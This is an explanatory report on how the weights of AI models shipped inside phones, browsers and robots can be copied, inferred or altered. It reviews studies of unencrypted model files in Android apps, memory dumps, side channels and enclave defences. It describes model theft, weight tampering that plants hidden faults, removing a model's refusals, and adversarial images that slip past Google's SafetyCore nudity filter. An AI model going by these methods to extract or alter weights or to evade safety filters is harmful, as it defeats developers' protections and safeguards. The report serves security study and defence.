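# Extracting and tampering with AI model weights inside physical devices

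## How AI models are stored and run inside devices

The best-known AI models run on company servers, and a user's phone or laptop only passes messages to them. A growing number run on edge devices instead, meaning phones, cameras, vehicles, robots and small computers that do the model's calculations themselves. The developer trains such a model elsewhere, compresses it and ships it inside the product or as a download. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 papers on attacks and defences, lists faster answers and keeping personal data on the device as the usual reasons for doing this. The drawback is that whoever holds the device also holds, in some form, the numbers that make the model work. Security researchers have been studying how far that person can copy those numbers, infer them from physical measurements or change them.

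### Weights and architecture

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Take a very small layer with three inputs (a, b and c) and two outputs:

first output = 0.82a − 0.47b + 0.13c + 0.10

second output = −0.31a + 0.88b + 0.45c − 0.20

If the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, the outputs are 0.37 and 2.60. The layer then replaces any negative output with zero (neither is negative here) and passes both numbers to the next layer.

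The eight fixed numbers in those formulas are the weights. Training sets them, and they determine what the network does. The architecture is the layout around them, in which each of the three inputs feeds both outputs and negative values are set to zero. Someone who knows only the architecture knows where the eight numbers belong but cannot compute a single output. Changing even one weight can change the result a great deal. For example, changing −0.47 to +0.47 raises the first output from 0.37 to 2.25. A language model does much the same arithmetic with billions of weights, arranged in many layers of several kinds.

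Developers commonly keep a finished model's weights at 16 bits each. Quantization stores them in fewer bits, which makes the model smaller and faster. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so a 4-bit version of the layer above might store whole numbers from −8 to 7 along with a shared step size of 0.12. The six multipliers become 7, −4 and 1 in the first row and −3, 7 and 4 in the second. Multiplying these by the step size and leaving the two added constants unchanged gives outputs of 0.34 and 2.56, compared with 0.37 and 2.60 from the original layer. A thief who perfectly copies the weights in a phone therefore gets the rounded model, while the more precise original stays with the developer.

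### How much memory a model needs

The memory for the weights alone is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight to turn bits into bytes.

| Weights in the model | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 4 GB | 2 GB | 1 GB |
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |

*Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026), a survey for practitioners, gives the size of Mistral-7B, a model of about 7 billion weights, as 13 GB with 16-bit weights and 7 GB with 8-bit weights.

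A model's name can understate how many weights it stores. Google names the two smallest members of Gemma 4, its family of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download), by their "effective" size. The E4B version has 4 billion effective weights, but Google's memory guide lists it at 17.9 GB at 16 bits per weight, including a 20% allowance for overhead. That implies seven to eight billion stored weights. The difference comes from large lookup tables, which take up space but need little calculation. A mobile version of the same model, which stores some layers at 2 bits per weight, takes up 2.5 GB.

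Phones badly need this kind of compression because apps can use only part of a phone's memory. According to Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026), a post by an engineer who works on phone models, an app can reliably use about 2 GB on an 8 GB phone. Running a model also takes more memory than its weights alone. In *MedPsy* (2026), a paper on small medical language models, memory use peaked at 2.6 GB when a quantized model with 1.7 billion weights ran on an Apple M5 Pro computer chip, although the weights need only about 1 GB. On a OnePlus 13 phone, that model and one with 4 billion weights each stayed within 4 GB. By 2026, the practical limit on flagship phones was roughly 4 billion weights at 4 bits each, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

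### What ships today

Older on-device models, such as those that sort photographs, typically take up megabytes, while language models take up gigabytes. To save space, several features usually share one base model, and each feature adds a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for its own task, as Google's *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* explains.

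Google's Chrome browser stores its built-in model, Gemini Nano, on the user's disk. The model comes in variants of around 2 and 4 billion weights, and Chrome tests the speed of the computer's graphics chip to choose between them, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025). Each update downloads a complete new set of weights. Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (2026) reported that the installed models take up about 4 GB.

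Google (2026) counted more than 140 million Android devices with Gemini Nano by April. The newest generation, Gemini Nano 4, was on far fewer devices in August, when Keverenge (2026), in *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?*, listed seven supported phones. Chou and Chang (2026), in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, say that Google builds Gemini Nano 4 on the public models Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, so anyone can download the base weights without extracting them from a phone. Only the changes Google makes to those weights could still be secret. The two base models need 2 GB and 4 GB of storage, according to InfoQ (2026).

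Apple does not publish its weights for download. In 2025 it described a phone model of about 3 billion weights, trained for 2-bit storage. That would take up about 0.75 GB, although *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* disputes that the scheme is a uniform 2 bits. The 2026 generation keeps a 3-billion-weight model and adds one with 20 billion, which *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* lists for Macs and the iPhone 17 Pro, Pro Max and Air from autumn 2026. At 4 bits, 20 billion weights would take up 10 GB, most of the 12 GB of working memory that MacStories reports for those phones. To avoid this, Apple keeps the full model in flash storage and loads only the 1 to 4 billion weights that a given request needs.

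Robot makers differ on whether to store model weights in the robot. SemiAnalysis reports that Figure runs its Helix model entirely on the robot, while Physical Intelligence runs its π0.7 model on a separate server chip and NVIDIA's 14-billion-weight DreamZero needs two server-class processors. According to Tinman Lab, Helix pairs a 7-billion-weight model that interprets the scene with an 80-million-weight model that moves the limbs. Someone who steals a Figure robot therefore also takes the weights, but a robot that relies on a server may contain none.

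A few designers go further and build the weights into the chip. The startup Taalas makes the HC1, a processor with Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B hard-wired into the silicon. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic says the chip mixes 3-bit and 6-bit weights and still accepts adapters, so an owner can adjust the model's behaviour even though the base weights are fixed. Taalas offers the chip as an online service, and AMD (2026), which agreed in August to buy the company, plans to use the technology alongside its data-centre GPUs. The chip is therefore not yet in devices that customers carry. For robots, *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026) proposes storing only some of a language model's weights in read-only memory.

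### From stored file to output

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trace a model's route through a device in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones. The model begins as a file in storage, which holds the trained weights, the architecture, a description of the inputs and outputs, and extras such as a vocabulary. If the developer has left the file unencrypted, anyone who can open that part of the storage can read all of it. Encryption protects the file in storage, but the device has to decrypt it before it can run the model.

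When an app calls the model, software known as a runtime loads the weights into working memory, normally in readable form. The runtime may also rearrange the model to suit the chip, and Separate Concerns describes splitting one model between a phone's main processor, graphics chip and neural processor. A device can therefore contain several versions of the same weights, and Huang and colleagues argue that protection has to cover all of them. Working memory is usually the place to look for the weights, but Apple's 20-billion-weight model is a partial exception because the complete set is in flash and working memory holds only the weights in use at any moment.

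The weights go from working memory to the accelerator, a chip or part of a chip built for neural-network arithmetic. In a desktop computer the accelerator often has its own memory. In phones and many robots it shares memory chips with the main processor, and in *Tessera*, Naskar (2026) tested whether this sharing exposes the weights. Using administrator rights and no software flaw, Naskar recovered every weight of three small networks, byte for byte, on an NVIDIA edge computer. Larger networks are probably not much safer, since reading memory involves no guesswork and a larger model only takes longer to read. The main obstacle is getting administrator rights, which the owner of a development board has by default but the owner of a locked phone usually does not.

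The weights are harder to reach inside the accelerator. Its own memory is tiny (4 MB on the machine that Naskar used), so a 2 GB model has to pass through in at least 500 pieces, each soon overwritten by the next. Ordinary software may be unable to read that memory. However, the chip's power use and electromagnetic signals are side channels that can carry information about the numbers in it. Some devices also run all or part of the model in a secure enclave, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the device.

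The model's output depends on its weights but does not contain them. Still, a large enough collection of questions and answers reveals a good deal about how the model behaves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists an interface that limits this leakage as an unmet need.

### Four levels of access

How exposed a model is depends on who is trying to reach it. Security researchers use the term "threat model" for the attackers, and the abilities those attackers have, that a protection should withstand. Many disagreements about whether weights are "safe" on a device come from people assuming different threat models.

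An ordinary app can send questions to a shared model and read its answers, but the operating system keeps the app out of other apps' files. TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* found that any website with a standard secure connection can run Chrome's model without even asking the user.

An owner with full software control can read whatever the hardware does not protect, including stored files and shared working memory. Huang and colleagues consider attacks on the stored model among the more practical, because attackers can work on their own installation for as long as they like. Observing a model as it runs is also practical on the attacker's own device, but much harder on a stranger's phone while it is in use.

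Someone with the device in a laboratory can bypass the software by probing the memory chips, recording side channels, causing errors on purpose (fault injection) or opening the processor itself. The costs vary widely. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for chips with fixed weights, estimates that copying a model from an ordinary GPU takes no special equipment, while reverse-engineering its own design would cost about $50,000. The $50,000 figure comes from work on cryptographic chips, not from an attack on a neural network, and the paper notes that power measurements might lower it. Defences often cover only some of these attacks. Naskar's proposed protection, for example, covers probing of the memory chips but excludes side channels, fault injection and opening the processor.

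An attacker in the supply chain can tamper with a device before the buyer receives it. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025) studies a chip with a built-in malicious circuit that leaks the model's weights while the device runs. The buyer would struggle to detect the circuit, because most tests for such circuits require the original design files or a chip known to be clean, and taking the chip apart destroys it.

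### Four aims

Attackers also want different things, and a success at one may be worth little for another.

An attacker's most modest aim is to learn the model's architecture. Competitors can use it to see how the developer built the model, and it can help attackers prepare other attacks. Gemini Nano 4's base design is public, so there is little left to learn about its architecture.

An attacker who copies a model's exact weights can run the model elsewhere or train it further. If the file or memory holding the weights is readable, the attacker only has to copy the data. Recovering the weights through physical measurement is far harder, and *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that nobody has yet recovered a complete set of exact weights this way under realistic conditions.

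An attacker can build a working imitation of a model without its weights. The attacker collects the model's answers, which may take no more access than an ordinary app has, and trains a new model to give similar ones. Huang and colleagues describe researchers who did this with Android apps and then used the imitation to find inputs that fooled the original. The imitation only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose, so the attack can succeed even if every weight stays secret.

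Changing a model's behaviour requires write access to its weights, while copying the model requires only read access. Huang and colleagues report an attack that rewrites selected weights in a model on a phone, planting a hidden fault while leaving its ordinary answers intact. They find that the hard part is working out which of the many weights to change. Every buyer of a product usually gets the same weights, so a thief can copy them from a single, legally bought unit. Altering that unit harms nobody else, so a saboteur must also get into the victim's device or persuade people to install the altered version. An owner who wants to remove a model's refusals doesn't face this obstacle, because they are altering their own device.

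## Three views on whether shipped weights can stay secret

Developers who ship models inside products get conflicting advice. Some security researchers tell them to assume the weights are already public. People who build secure hardware think they can make copying so expensive that few will try. Others think the worry is overblown, either because physical measurement cannot recover a large model or because anyone can already download something similar. These groups often have different attackers in mind, so some of their conclusions conflict less than they seem to.

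### The case for treating a shipped model as published

This view rests on the fact that a device has to decrypt a model before running it. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) judge them far from practical in *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, their survey of ways to copy models from phones and other small devices. Attackers in the survey who search a device's memory expect to find a readable copy there, however many times the developer has encrypted the file.

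In their survey, Nayan and colleagues imagine an attacker, Alice, and a defender, Bob, whose health app runs a diagnostic model on the phone. Alice unpacks the app and finds that Bob has encrypted the model. She then looks in the phone's memory while the app is running, so Bob moves the model into a secure enclave. She monitors the traffic between the enclave and the rest of the phone, and Bob scrambles it. Finally, she sends the model questions and trains an imitation on the answers, so Bob makes the answers slightly misleading. The survey leaves the contest unresolved and concludes that no single type of defence is enough.

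Alice has the advantage because she needs only one route, while Bob has to block them all. She also owns the phone, so she can take it offline, where Bob cannot watch her or send a security update, and keep trying for as long as she likes.

The obvious reply is to use secure enclaves, which are designed to keep secrets from whoever runs the machine. Bruce Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes them as separating three roles: running the chip, securing the chip and controlling the data. In a data centre, the cloud company runs the chip, the chipmaker secures it and the customer controls the data. In a phone with a secret model, the phone's owner runs the chip, the chipmaker secures it and the model's developer controls the data. In both cases, the party controlling the data keeps its secret on a machine that belongs to someone else.

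Schneier was writing about TEE.fail, an attack that defeated server enclaves from three chipmakers by tapping the connection to a memory chip. He accepted that the attack requires physical access, but said this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." Some of his readers disagreed. One commented that enclaves mainly protect data from malicious software on the same machine and prove which code is running, and that they would need to be tamper-proofed like specialised security modules to resist every physical attack. On that view, enclaves are meant to do less than Schneier expects, so they offer little reassurance to a developer whose customers hold the hardware.

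A single successful extraction can also expose the weights permanently. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer may be able to stop further downloads of released weights but cannot revoke existing copies, which people can pass directly to one another. Meta restricted who could obtain the weights of its first LLaMA model in 2023, but they leaked online.

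If all this is right, the developer of a phone model should take the same precautions as someone releasing an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, describes what those precautions might be. Because developers cannot monitor or withdraw an open-weight model, the framework recommends that they act on signs of dangerous abilities earlier than they would have to with a closed model.

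Nayan and colleagues concede that ordinary encryption is highly effective against large-scale copying. They also acknowledge that taking models from memory is slow, partly because some apps require registration before they will run the model, and that side-channel attacks do not scale either. They add that a thief may struggle to use a stolen model without knowing what its inputs and outputs mean.

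These concessions describe serious obstacles for a thief harvesting models from thousands of apps, but they matter less to one who wants a single valuable model. That thief can spend weeks on it and, because every unit usually carries the same weights, needs to succeed only once. The difficulty with inputs and outputs also largely disappears with a language model, because both are text.

### The case for protecting weights with hardware

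Designers of secure hardware accept much of this argument. They agree that encrypting the file is not enough, and they do not promise perfect secrecy. They aim to remove the easy methods of copying, so that an attacker has to find a flaw in a small, well-guarded piece of software or attack the chips themselves.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, apply this idea to language models on phones. They aim to stop a curious user or malicious app that has taken over the phone's operating system from reading the decrypted weights in memory. Their system uses TrustZone, an enclave technology common in phones with Arm processors. The model file stays encrypted in storage, and the phone decrypts it only into memory that the hardware blocks the main operating system from accessing. An attacker who controls that operating system would still find only encrypted weights. The neural processor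 switches to the enclave while it runs the model, then returns to serving other apps.

Wang and colleagues make a mainly commercial case for protecting weights. A model may cost millions of dollars to develop, and its developer could lose a lead over competitors if it leaks. A defence that stops ordinary users and rival apps may therefore be worth having even if a well-equipped laboratory could defeat it.

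Wang and colleagues do exclude physical attacks on memory from their threat model, because TrustZone does not itself encrypt memory, and they expect future hardware to deal with such attacks. They also exclude side channels, which they leave to other defences. The design relies on the enclave's own operating system, its driver for the neural processor and the program that runs the model. They keep the driver small because each extra line of trusted code could contain a flaw.

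Another approach is to withhold the weights until the device shows it is in a safe state. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends this for places such as factories, hospitals, shops and vehicles. The device's hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement of what software the device is running. A verifier compares the attestation with an approved configuration, and also checks records of where the model and its supporting files came from and how they were built. Microsoft wants both checks because either the device or the model could be compromised while the other is sound. The verifier releases the weights, or the keys that decrypt them, only if both checks pass.

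Microsoft treats this release of the key as a renewable lease that expires once fresh evidence from the device no longer matches the approved state. This is clearly better than putting the key inside the app, a mistake that Nayan and colleagues report. Someone who steals a switched-off device gets an encrypted file without the key, provided the device has not stored the key in a form the thief can read.

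Although the lease can stop a device from obtaining the keys again, it cannot erase existing copies. Offline devices cannot receive a cancellation, so they have to enforce the rules themselves. Microsoft advises postponing risky operations when the hardware cannot provide acceptable evidence, which may be awkward for a robot or vehicle bought to work offline.

Microsoft acknowledges that attackers may have physical access to the device. It claims protection only within the hardware platform's "documented threat model", and it relies on physical security for anything that attestation cannot detect. This suits a hospital that wants to keep intruders away from its own equipment, but it is less useful to a model developer who distrusts the customer, because the customer controls the building where the device is kept.

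The best argument against treating every shipped model as published is that attackers have limited time and money. Most people will not try to copy a model if doing so takes specialists and a laboratory, and if the developer replaces the model every few months, the copy may be out of date by the time they succeed. This argument is strong when rivals must each fund their own attack, but weaker if the first successful attacker posts the weights online, because everyone else can then get them for free.

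### The case that physical recovery is impractical

Rakin (2026), a researcher who works on the attacks, offers a different kind of reassurance. *Spilling the Neural Tea*, his post on a blog of the Association for Computing Machinery's computer-architecture group, reviews the use of side channels to reconstruct neural networks. He accepts that attackers have a motive, since a model such as GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, but he doubts that they could obtain an exact copy of a large model through measurement.

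Rakin's main reason is the size of modern language models. Researchers have recovered both the architecture and the weights of simple networks from physical measurements, but language models have billions of weights, and Rakin writes that no existing side channel can recover them predictably at that scale. He calls exact recovery of a large model practically impossible. Attackers could fill the gaps by training a copy on some of the original data, but he notes that they may not have access to it.

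Rakin then qualifies his own conclusion by distinguishing an exact copy of a model from a useful one. A thief only needs a model that gives the same output as the original for every input the thief cares about, and many different sets of weights might do that. Rakin thinks that even coarse information about the original weights, such as how many of them are zero, could help an attacker train such a model. The architecture is often easier to reproduce than the weights, since most products use a variant of a well-known design.

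He is sceptical only about extracting weights by measurement, not about reading them directly from a file or from memory. Rakin and Nayan and colleagues can therefore both be right. His argument matters most for devices whose software routes are closed off, so it supports enclave designers more than it supports developers who do nothing to protect their weights.

### The case that exposure adds little

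Some policy researchers would say the debate should be about how much harm a copy would add to a world that already has open-weight models, search engines and other tools, not about how hard the weights are to copy. They call this added harm "marginal risk", meaning the risk with the weights available minus the risk without them.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues argued in favour of models whose developers deliberately publish the weights. They ask anyone who warns of a danger to take six steps. The first three are to specify the threat (including who would carry it out and with what resources), estimate how much of the risk already exists, and describe the defences already in place. The other three are to give evidence that open models add to the risk, assess how easily new defences could cope, and state the remaining uncertainties. Six of the seven earlier analyses they examined were incomplete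 by this standard. Kapoor and colleagues stress that those analyses may still be right, but the analyses do not on their own show that open models increased the risk.

Using this method, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models to find flaws first. But they judged it high for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let unskilled users depict a chosen person and the safeguards are easy to bypass. Many of these models also run on an ordinary phone or laptop, so it is unrealistic to stop them spreading. The cybersecurity judgement dates from February 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues expected the risks to change as models improved.

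The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, or NTIA, adopted a stricter version in its 2024 report on open-weight models. It counts a risk as marginal only if the risk meets three conditions:

- It is greater when the weights are widely available than when they are not.
- It is greater than the risk from non-AI technology, or from AI models outside the report's category of powerful general-purpose models. NTIA gives models with fewer than 10 billion weights as an example of what falls outside.
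- It comes from future releases, over and above models that people can already download.

The reasoning of Kapoor and colleagues and of NTIA also applies to extracting weights from devices, though neither was writing about that. Copying a phone model gives someone no new ability if a free model can do the same things. Gemini Nano 4 is close to the ideal case, since its base weights are public. Under NTIA's second condition, a typical phone model of 3 or 4 billion weights would be part of the baseline for measuring new risks. Apple's 20-billion-weight model would not, although the number of weights is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

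Regulators and companies have applied this reasoning to theft. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code published in 2025, commits developers of the most advanced models to protecting the weights. It exempts any model that is less capable than the best model with publicly downloadable weights, but not one that equals it. The drafters expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, so most phone models are probably outside its scope anyway.

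Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also allows the company to lower the security it recommends for a model if similar public models have weaker protection. Google argues that stronger security brings only a limited benefit in that situation. The framework adds that its security recommendations will do little good unless the whole industry follows them.

### Objections to the marginal-risk argument

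The people who rely on marginal risk were the first to warn about its limits. NTIA says that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another. It also says that most research examines models that are already out, so evidence of harm may arrive too late to prevent their release. Kapoor and colleagues say their method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

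Later critics focus on the choice of baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) contrasts a baseline without modern AI with one that includes the riskiest models already available. With the second baseline, each new model can look only slightly riskier than the last while total risk climbs to an unacceptable level. The paper found that AI companies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

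Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider marginal risk a sensible idea in general but object to companies using their competitors as the baseline. They found at least six companies whose safety policies refer to this comparison, explicitly or implicitly. They doubt that a company can judge a rival's abilities and safeguards accurately enough to justify relaxing its own. They also argue that some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users, and that people could combine two models to do things neither could do alone. They compare the practice to aircraft manufacturing, where a company could hardly ask a regulator to allow weaker safety measures because a competitor's planes had killed more people.

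Their concern about judging a rival is weaker when the comparison is with an open-weight model, because anyone can download and test it. Their concern about slipping standards still applies, because each leak or release can be used to excuse the next.

*marginal risk is bs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects the concept of marginal risk outright. It argues that other people's recklessness does not excuse one's own, and that a developer can make any increase in risk look acceptable by splitting it into smaller steps. If ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total rises by about 10%. The essay also argues that with three to ten leading developers, each would be responsible for roughly a third to a tenth of the danger, which is hardly negligible.

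A commenter showed that one developer's marginal share can be much smaller than that. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90% chance of being unsafe. The chance of disaster is (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9, or 86.4%, with two developers and (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or about 89.3%, with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points. This corrects the essay's arithmetic but also supports its argument, because each of the three could truthfully call its own contribution small while the total approached 90%. The stakes with a phone model are far lower, but a series of leaks could follow the same pattern.

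The argument concerns abilities that people could get elsewhere, but some harms from stealing a device's model depend on having that particular model's weights. Nayan and colleagues warn that a thief could study a stolen face-recognition model to find inputs that fool it, then use them against other people's devices. The thief might also be able to infer private facts about the training data. A free model of similar quality would be a poor substitute for either purpose. The argument also leaves out the developer's commercial loss.

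### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to six questions, and some of the answers make others less important.

1. Can software alone copy the weights? The advice to treat a shipped model as published is strongest if the answer is usually yes. An attacker who can read the weights from a file or from memory has no need for measurements, and Rakin's point about size offers no protection.

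2. Can physical measurement recover the weights of a large model? This matters mainly when a device has blocked the software routes. The answer also depends on whether the attacker wants an exact copy or, as Rakin suggests, one that behaves the same way where it counts.

3. Can hardware faults change the weights in a way that is useful to an attacker? Secrecy and marginal risk are largely beside the point here. A saboteur wants a particular device to misbehave, and that device may need protection even if its weights are free to download.

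4. Do enclaves withstand the device's owner? Schneier expects them to resist physical access, whereas Wang and colleagues designed theirs for an owner who attacks through software. An enclave could succeed by their standard and fail by his.

5. Does safety training survive exposure? Google, NTIA and Kapoor and colleagues all accept that someone with the weights may be able to remove a model's safeguards. NTIA and Kapoor and colleagues also point out that users can get around some of a closed model's safeguards without having its weights. Tse and colleagues add that the cost of retraining the very largest models limits this kind of misuse to well-resourced groups, a barrier that is much lower for a model small enough to fit in a phone.

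6. Does exposure spread anything new? The marginal-risk argument depends on a comparable model being available already. That has to be checked for each device model, and for each specialised ability that its developer has added, because a match in general ability could hide a difference in the one skill that matters.

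## Copying models from apps, storage and data connections

The easiest way to copy a model is to find its file. If a developer has packed the model into an app, an attacker may not need a phone, because anyone can download the app from a store and unpack it on a computer.

### Why a model is easier to copy than a program

Most software reaches the user as machine instructions. A rival who wants to reuse one part of a program has to work out which instructions belong to that part and what they do. A model file usually contains no such instructions. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine explain in *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) that the runtime supplies them, so anyone with the right runtime can run a copied model.

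Only a few runtimes are widely used, because few companies want to repeat the extensive work of tuning every kind of layer to every kind of chip. Most are open source. Each reads a standard file format with recognisable features, so an attacker can find the model by searching an app's files. An attacker who has learned to read one model in a given format can also read others in that format, whatever their purpose.

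Some developers compile the model into machine instructions instead of storing it in a standard format, which leaves no easily recognised file. Several projects, including *NeuroDeX* (2025), aim to turn such instructions back into a model. Huang and colleagues describe another project that recovers a version the attacker can train further.

Encrypting the model file hides its recognisable features, so a simple search no longer finds it. But the app still has to decrypt the model to run it. An open-source runtime makes the decrypted copy easier to capture on the attacker's own device, because anyone can look up which part of the runtime receives the model. Downloading the model for each use without saving it to storage has the same weakness. Nayan and colleagues mention a tool that recovered models from memory even after developers had encrypted them three times.

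### How many apps protect their models

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 46,753 Android apps from one American and two Chinese stores. It found on-device models in 1,468 apps, and developers had encrypted the models in 866 of those apps (59%). The encryption rate varied widely between stores.

| App store | Apps examined | Apps with on-device models | Apps with encrypted models |
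|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play (US) | 12,711 | 178 | 47 (26%) |
| Tencent My App (China) | 2,192 | 159 | 78 (49%) |
| 360 Mobile Assistant (China) | 31,850 | 1,131 | 741 (66%) |

Part of the difference may come from who made the models. Developers who used open-source software such as Google's TensorFlow protected about a quarter of their models, compared with about three quarters for software from SenseTime, a Chinese company that licenses its models to other developers. But only about 20% of the SenseTime models in the sample were unique, so a thief who extracted one could have the model used in many apps.

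Sun and colleagues then tried to recover encrypted models from memory. They favoured apps that shared their models with many other apps and that covered a range of frameworks. They got the AI feature running in 29 apps and recovered models from 18 of them (62%). Because other apps used the same models, the leaks affected 347 apps. In 12 of the 18 cases, a decrypted copy remained in memory the app had finished using. The team did not pick the 29 apps at random, so 62% is not a reliable failure rate for encrypted apps in general.

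Many developers seem not to have thought about the problem. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors, and five replied. Two of those had been unaware of the leaks or their impact, and two knew about the impact but had no good solution.

Nayan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger collection of about 210,000 Android app packages from 2020 onwards. The packages contained 16,500 models, of which 3,000 were distinct. The researchers used the detection tool that Sun's team had built, and could extract 48.81% of all the models, and 33.83% of the distinct ones, without encountering any protection. The success rate rose over the period, even though more defences had become available.

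The gap between those two percentages means that unprotected models turned up more often, about eight times each on average, compared with about four for protected ones. Developers may reuse unprotected models more. The counting method could also contribute to the gap, because it counts two copies of the same model as different models if developers encrypted them with different keys.

Nayan and colleagues suspect that so many developers skip encryption because of the available tools, many of which work only with one vendor's products. The few tools that researchers have built focus on TensorFlow, but only about 7% of the models in the collection were pure TensorFlow models. Slow decryption does not explain the lack of encryption, since a Pixel 6 phone took 0.02 seconds to decrypt a 1 MB model file.

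Nayan and colleagues had far less success than Sun's team in taking encrypted models from memory. They found only 27 distinct encrypted models in formats that the extraction tool could handle, picked ten at random and recovered no complete, usable model. They could not attach the tool to some apps, and in others the AI feature never started. Some apps required a phone number from a particular country, and banking apps a local bank account. The tool also had trouble locating where a model began and ended in memory.

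The two results differ less than they appear to, because Sun's 29 apps were ones in which the AI feature had already run, whereas Nayan and colleagues counted an app as a failure if its AI feature never ran. Registration forms and awkward software seem to have protected those ten models at least as much as encryption did. A thief with an account at the right bank would get past some of those obstacles.

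A thief who doesn't know what a model's inputs and outputs mean can also take the app's code for using the model. *NeuroDeX* describes a tool called DeMistify, which extracts both the model and this code and successfully ran 82.73% of the models.

By 2026, developers had options beyond plain encryption. One method that Huang and colleagues review disguises the weights so that correct values emerge only when certain parts of the model run together. It reduced the share of weights an attacker could extract from 98.76% to 52.52%, but increased memory use by 28.1%. Another ties the model to its own app, so that a stolen copy gives wrong answers without the right key. It worked on 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to start-up time.

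Both methods have the same weakness as encryption, because everything the genuine app needs is on the owner's device, and the owner can modify the software that checks the key. Huang and colleagues still call model stealing "far from trivial", because the attacker must start from scratch when a developer uses custom encryption and an unusual framework.

Their survey also gives an indirect measure of how many models an outsider can open. The researchers built THEMIS, a tool that helps owners prove theft by hiding a mark of ownership in a finished model. To add the mark, THEMIS must open the model and rewrite some of its weights. It succeeded in 327 of 403 AI apps from Google Play (81%) and failed on apps that block repackaging or use unfamiliar decryption methods. This success rate suggests that most of these apps did little to stop anyone from reading or changing their models.

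These figures mostly concern small models in third-party apps. Nayan and colleagues' results cover 2020 to 2023, before language models became common on phones, so they are a poor guide to how well Apple or Google protects a model of several gigabytes. However, a large company's features are not necessarily protected, as one of Google's own services showed in 2025.

### What a copied image filter made possible

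SafetyCore is a Google service that appeared on Android phones in November 2024. It runs a model on the phone to check images for sensitive content such as nudity, so the images don't have to leave the device. When Guyomard and colleagues studied it, only Google Messages used the service. If the model flagged an image, the app blurred it and showed a warning.

On a Pixel 6, the researchers found the model unencrypted among the files the service had downloaded. They worked out that it takes a small colour image and returns four scores. Explicit test images raised some of those scores above 0.5, while harmless ones did not.

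The file held quantized weights, stored as 8-bit whole numbers. Such a file also has to contain the numbers for converting them back, which anyone holding the file can use:

approximate weight = scale × (stored number − offset)

With a scale of 0.02 and an offset of 3, for example, a stored 28 becomes 0.50. The result only approximates the developer's original, but Guyomard and colleagues found no significant difference between the quantized model and their reconstruction.

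They wanted the reconstruction to find images that would fool the filter. During training, a developer calculates how to change each weight so that the model makes smaller errors. Someone with a copy of the finished model can use the same kind of calculation to find how to change each pixel of a picture so that the model makes a larger error. These changes can be too slight for a person to notice and still change the model's answer. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

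Guyomard and colleagues could use this to make the filter blur a harmless picture or let an explicit one through. Google cannot fix this by training the model to recognise one altered picture, because an attacker can generate countless others. Training on many such pictures helps somewhat but tends to make the model worse at its normal task.

All three authors work for Skyld AI, a company that protects models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that unprotected models are dangerous. Others can easily check their main finding, because any owner of the phone could find the file. Their warning that encryption would not have been enough is plausible given Sun's results, but the SafetyCore case did not test it, because Google had not encrypted the model.

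An attacker can sometimes fool a model without copying it. Huang and colleagues describe a study of 53 Android apps whose developers had adapted publicly available models. The researchers fooled 38 of the apps by building similar models from the same public originals. Encrypting the adapted weights gives limited protection against this attack if the attacker can identify the original.

### Recording the model on its way to the chip

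A model can also leak while it travels inside a device. Some small computers run AI on a separate accelerator, so the main processor must first send the weights there.

In *Side-Channel Attacks against Neural Network Hardware Accelerators*, a master's thesis at the University of Lübeck, Treff (2021) studied the Neural Compute Stick 2, a USB accelerator Intel made for products such as smart cameras and drones. The host computer sends the whole model to the stick in one burst, and a recorder between the two can capture both the weights and the layout. Intel had not documented the data format, but Treff worked it out from public source code and some reverse engineering. Someone with full control of the host computer could capture the same data without any extra hardware.

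Treff tested a copy of a small model that recognises handwritten digits. The copy and the original gave different answers on only one of 70,000 images, a badly written 9. The original scored it 49.95% for a 4 and 48.41% for a 9, while the copy favoured 9 by a similarly small margin. Treff attributes the difference to rounding.

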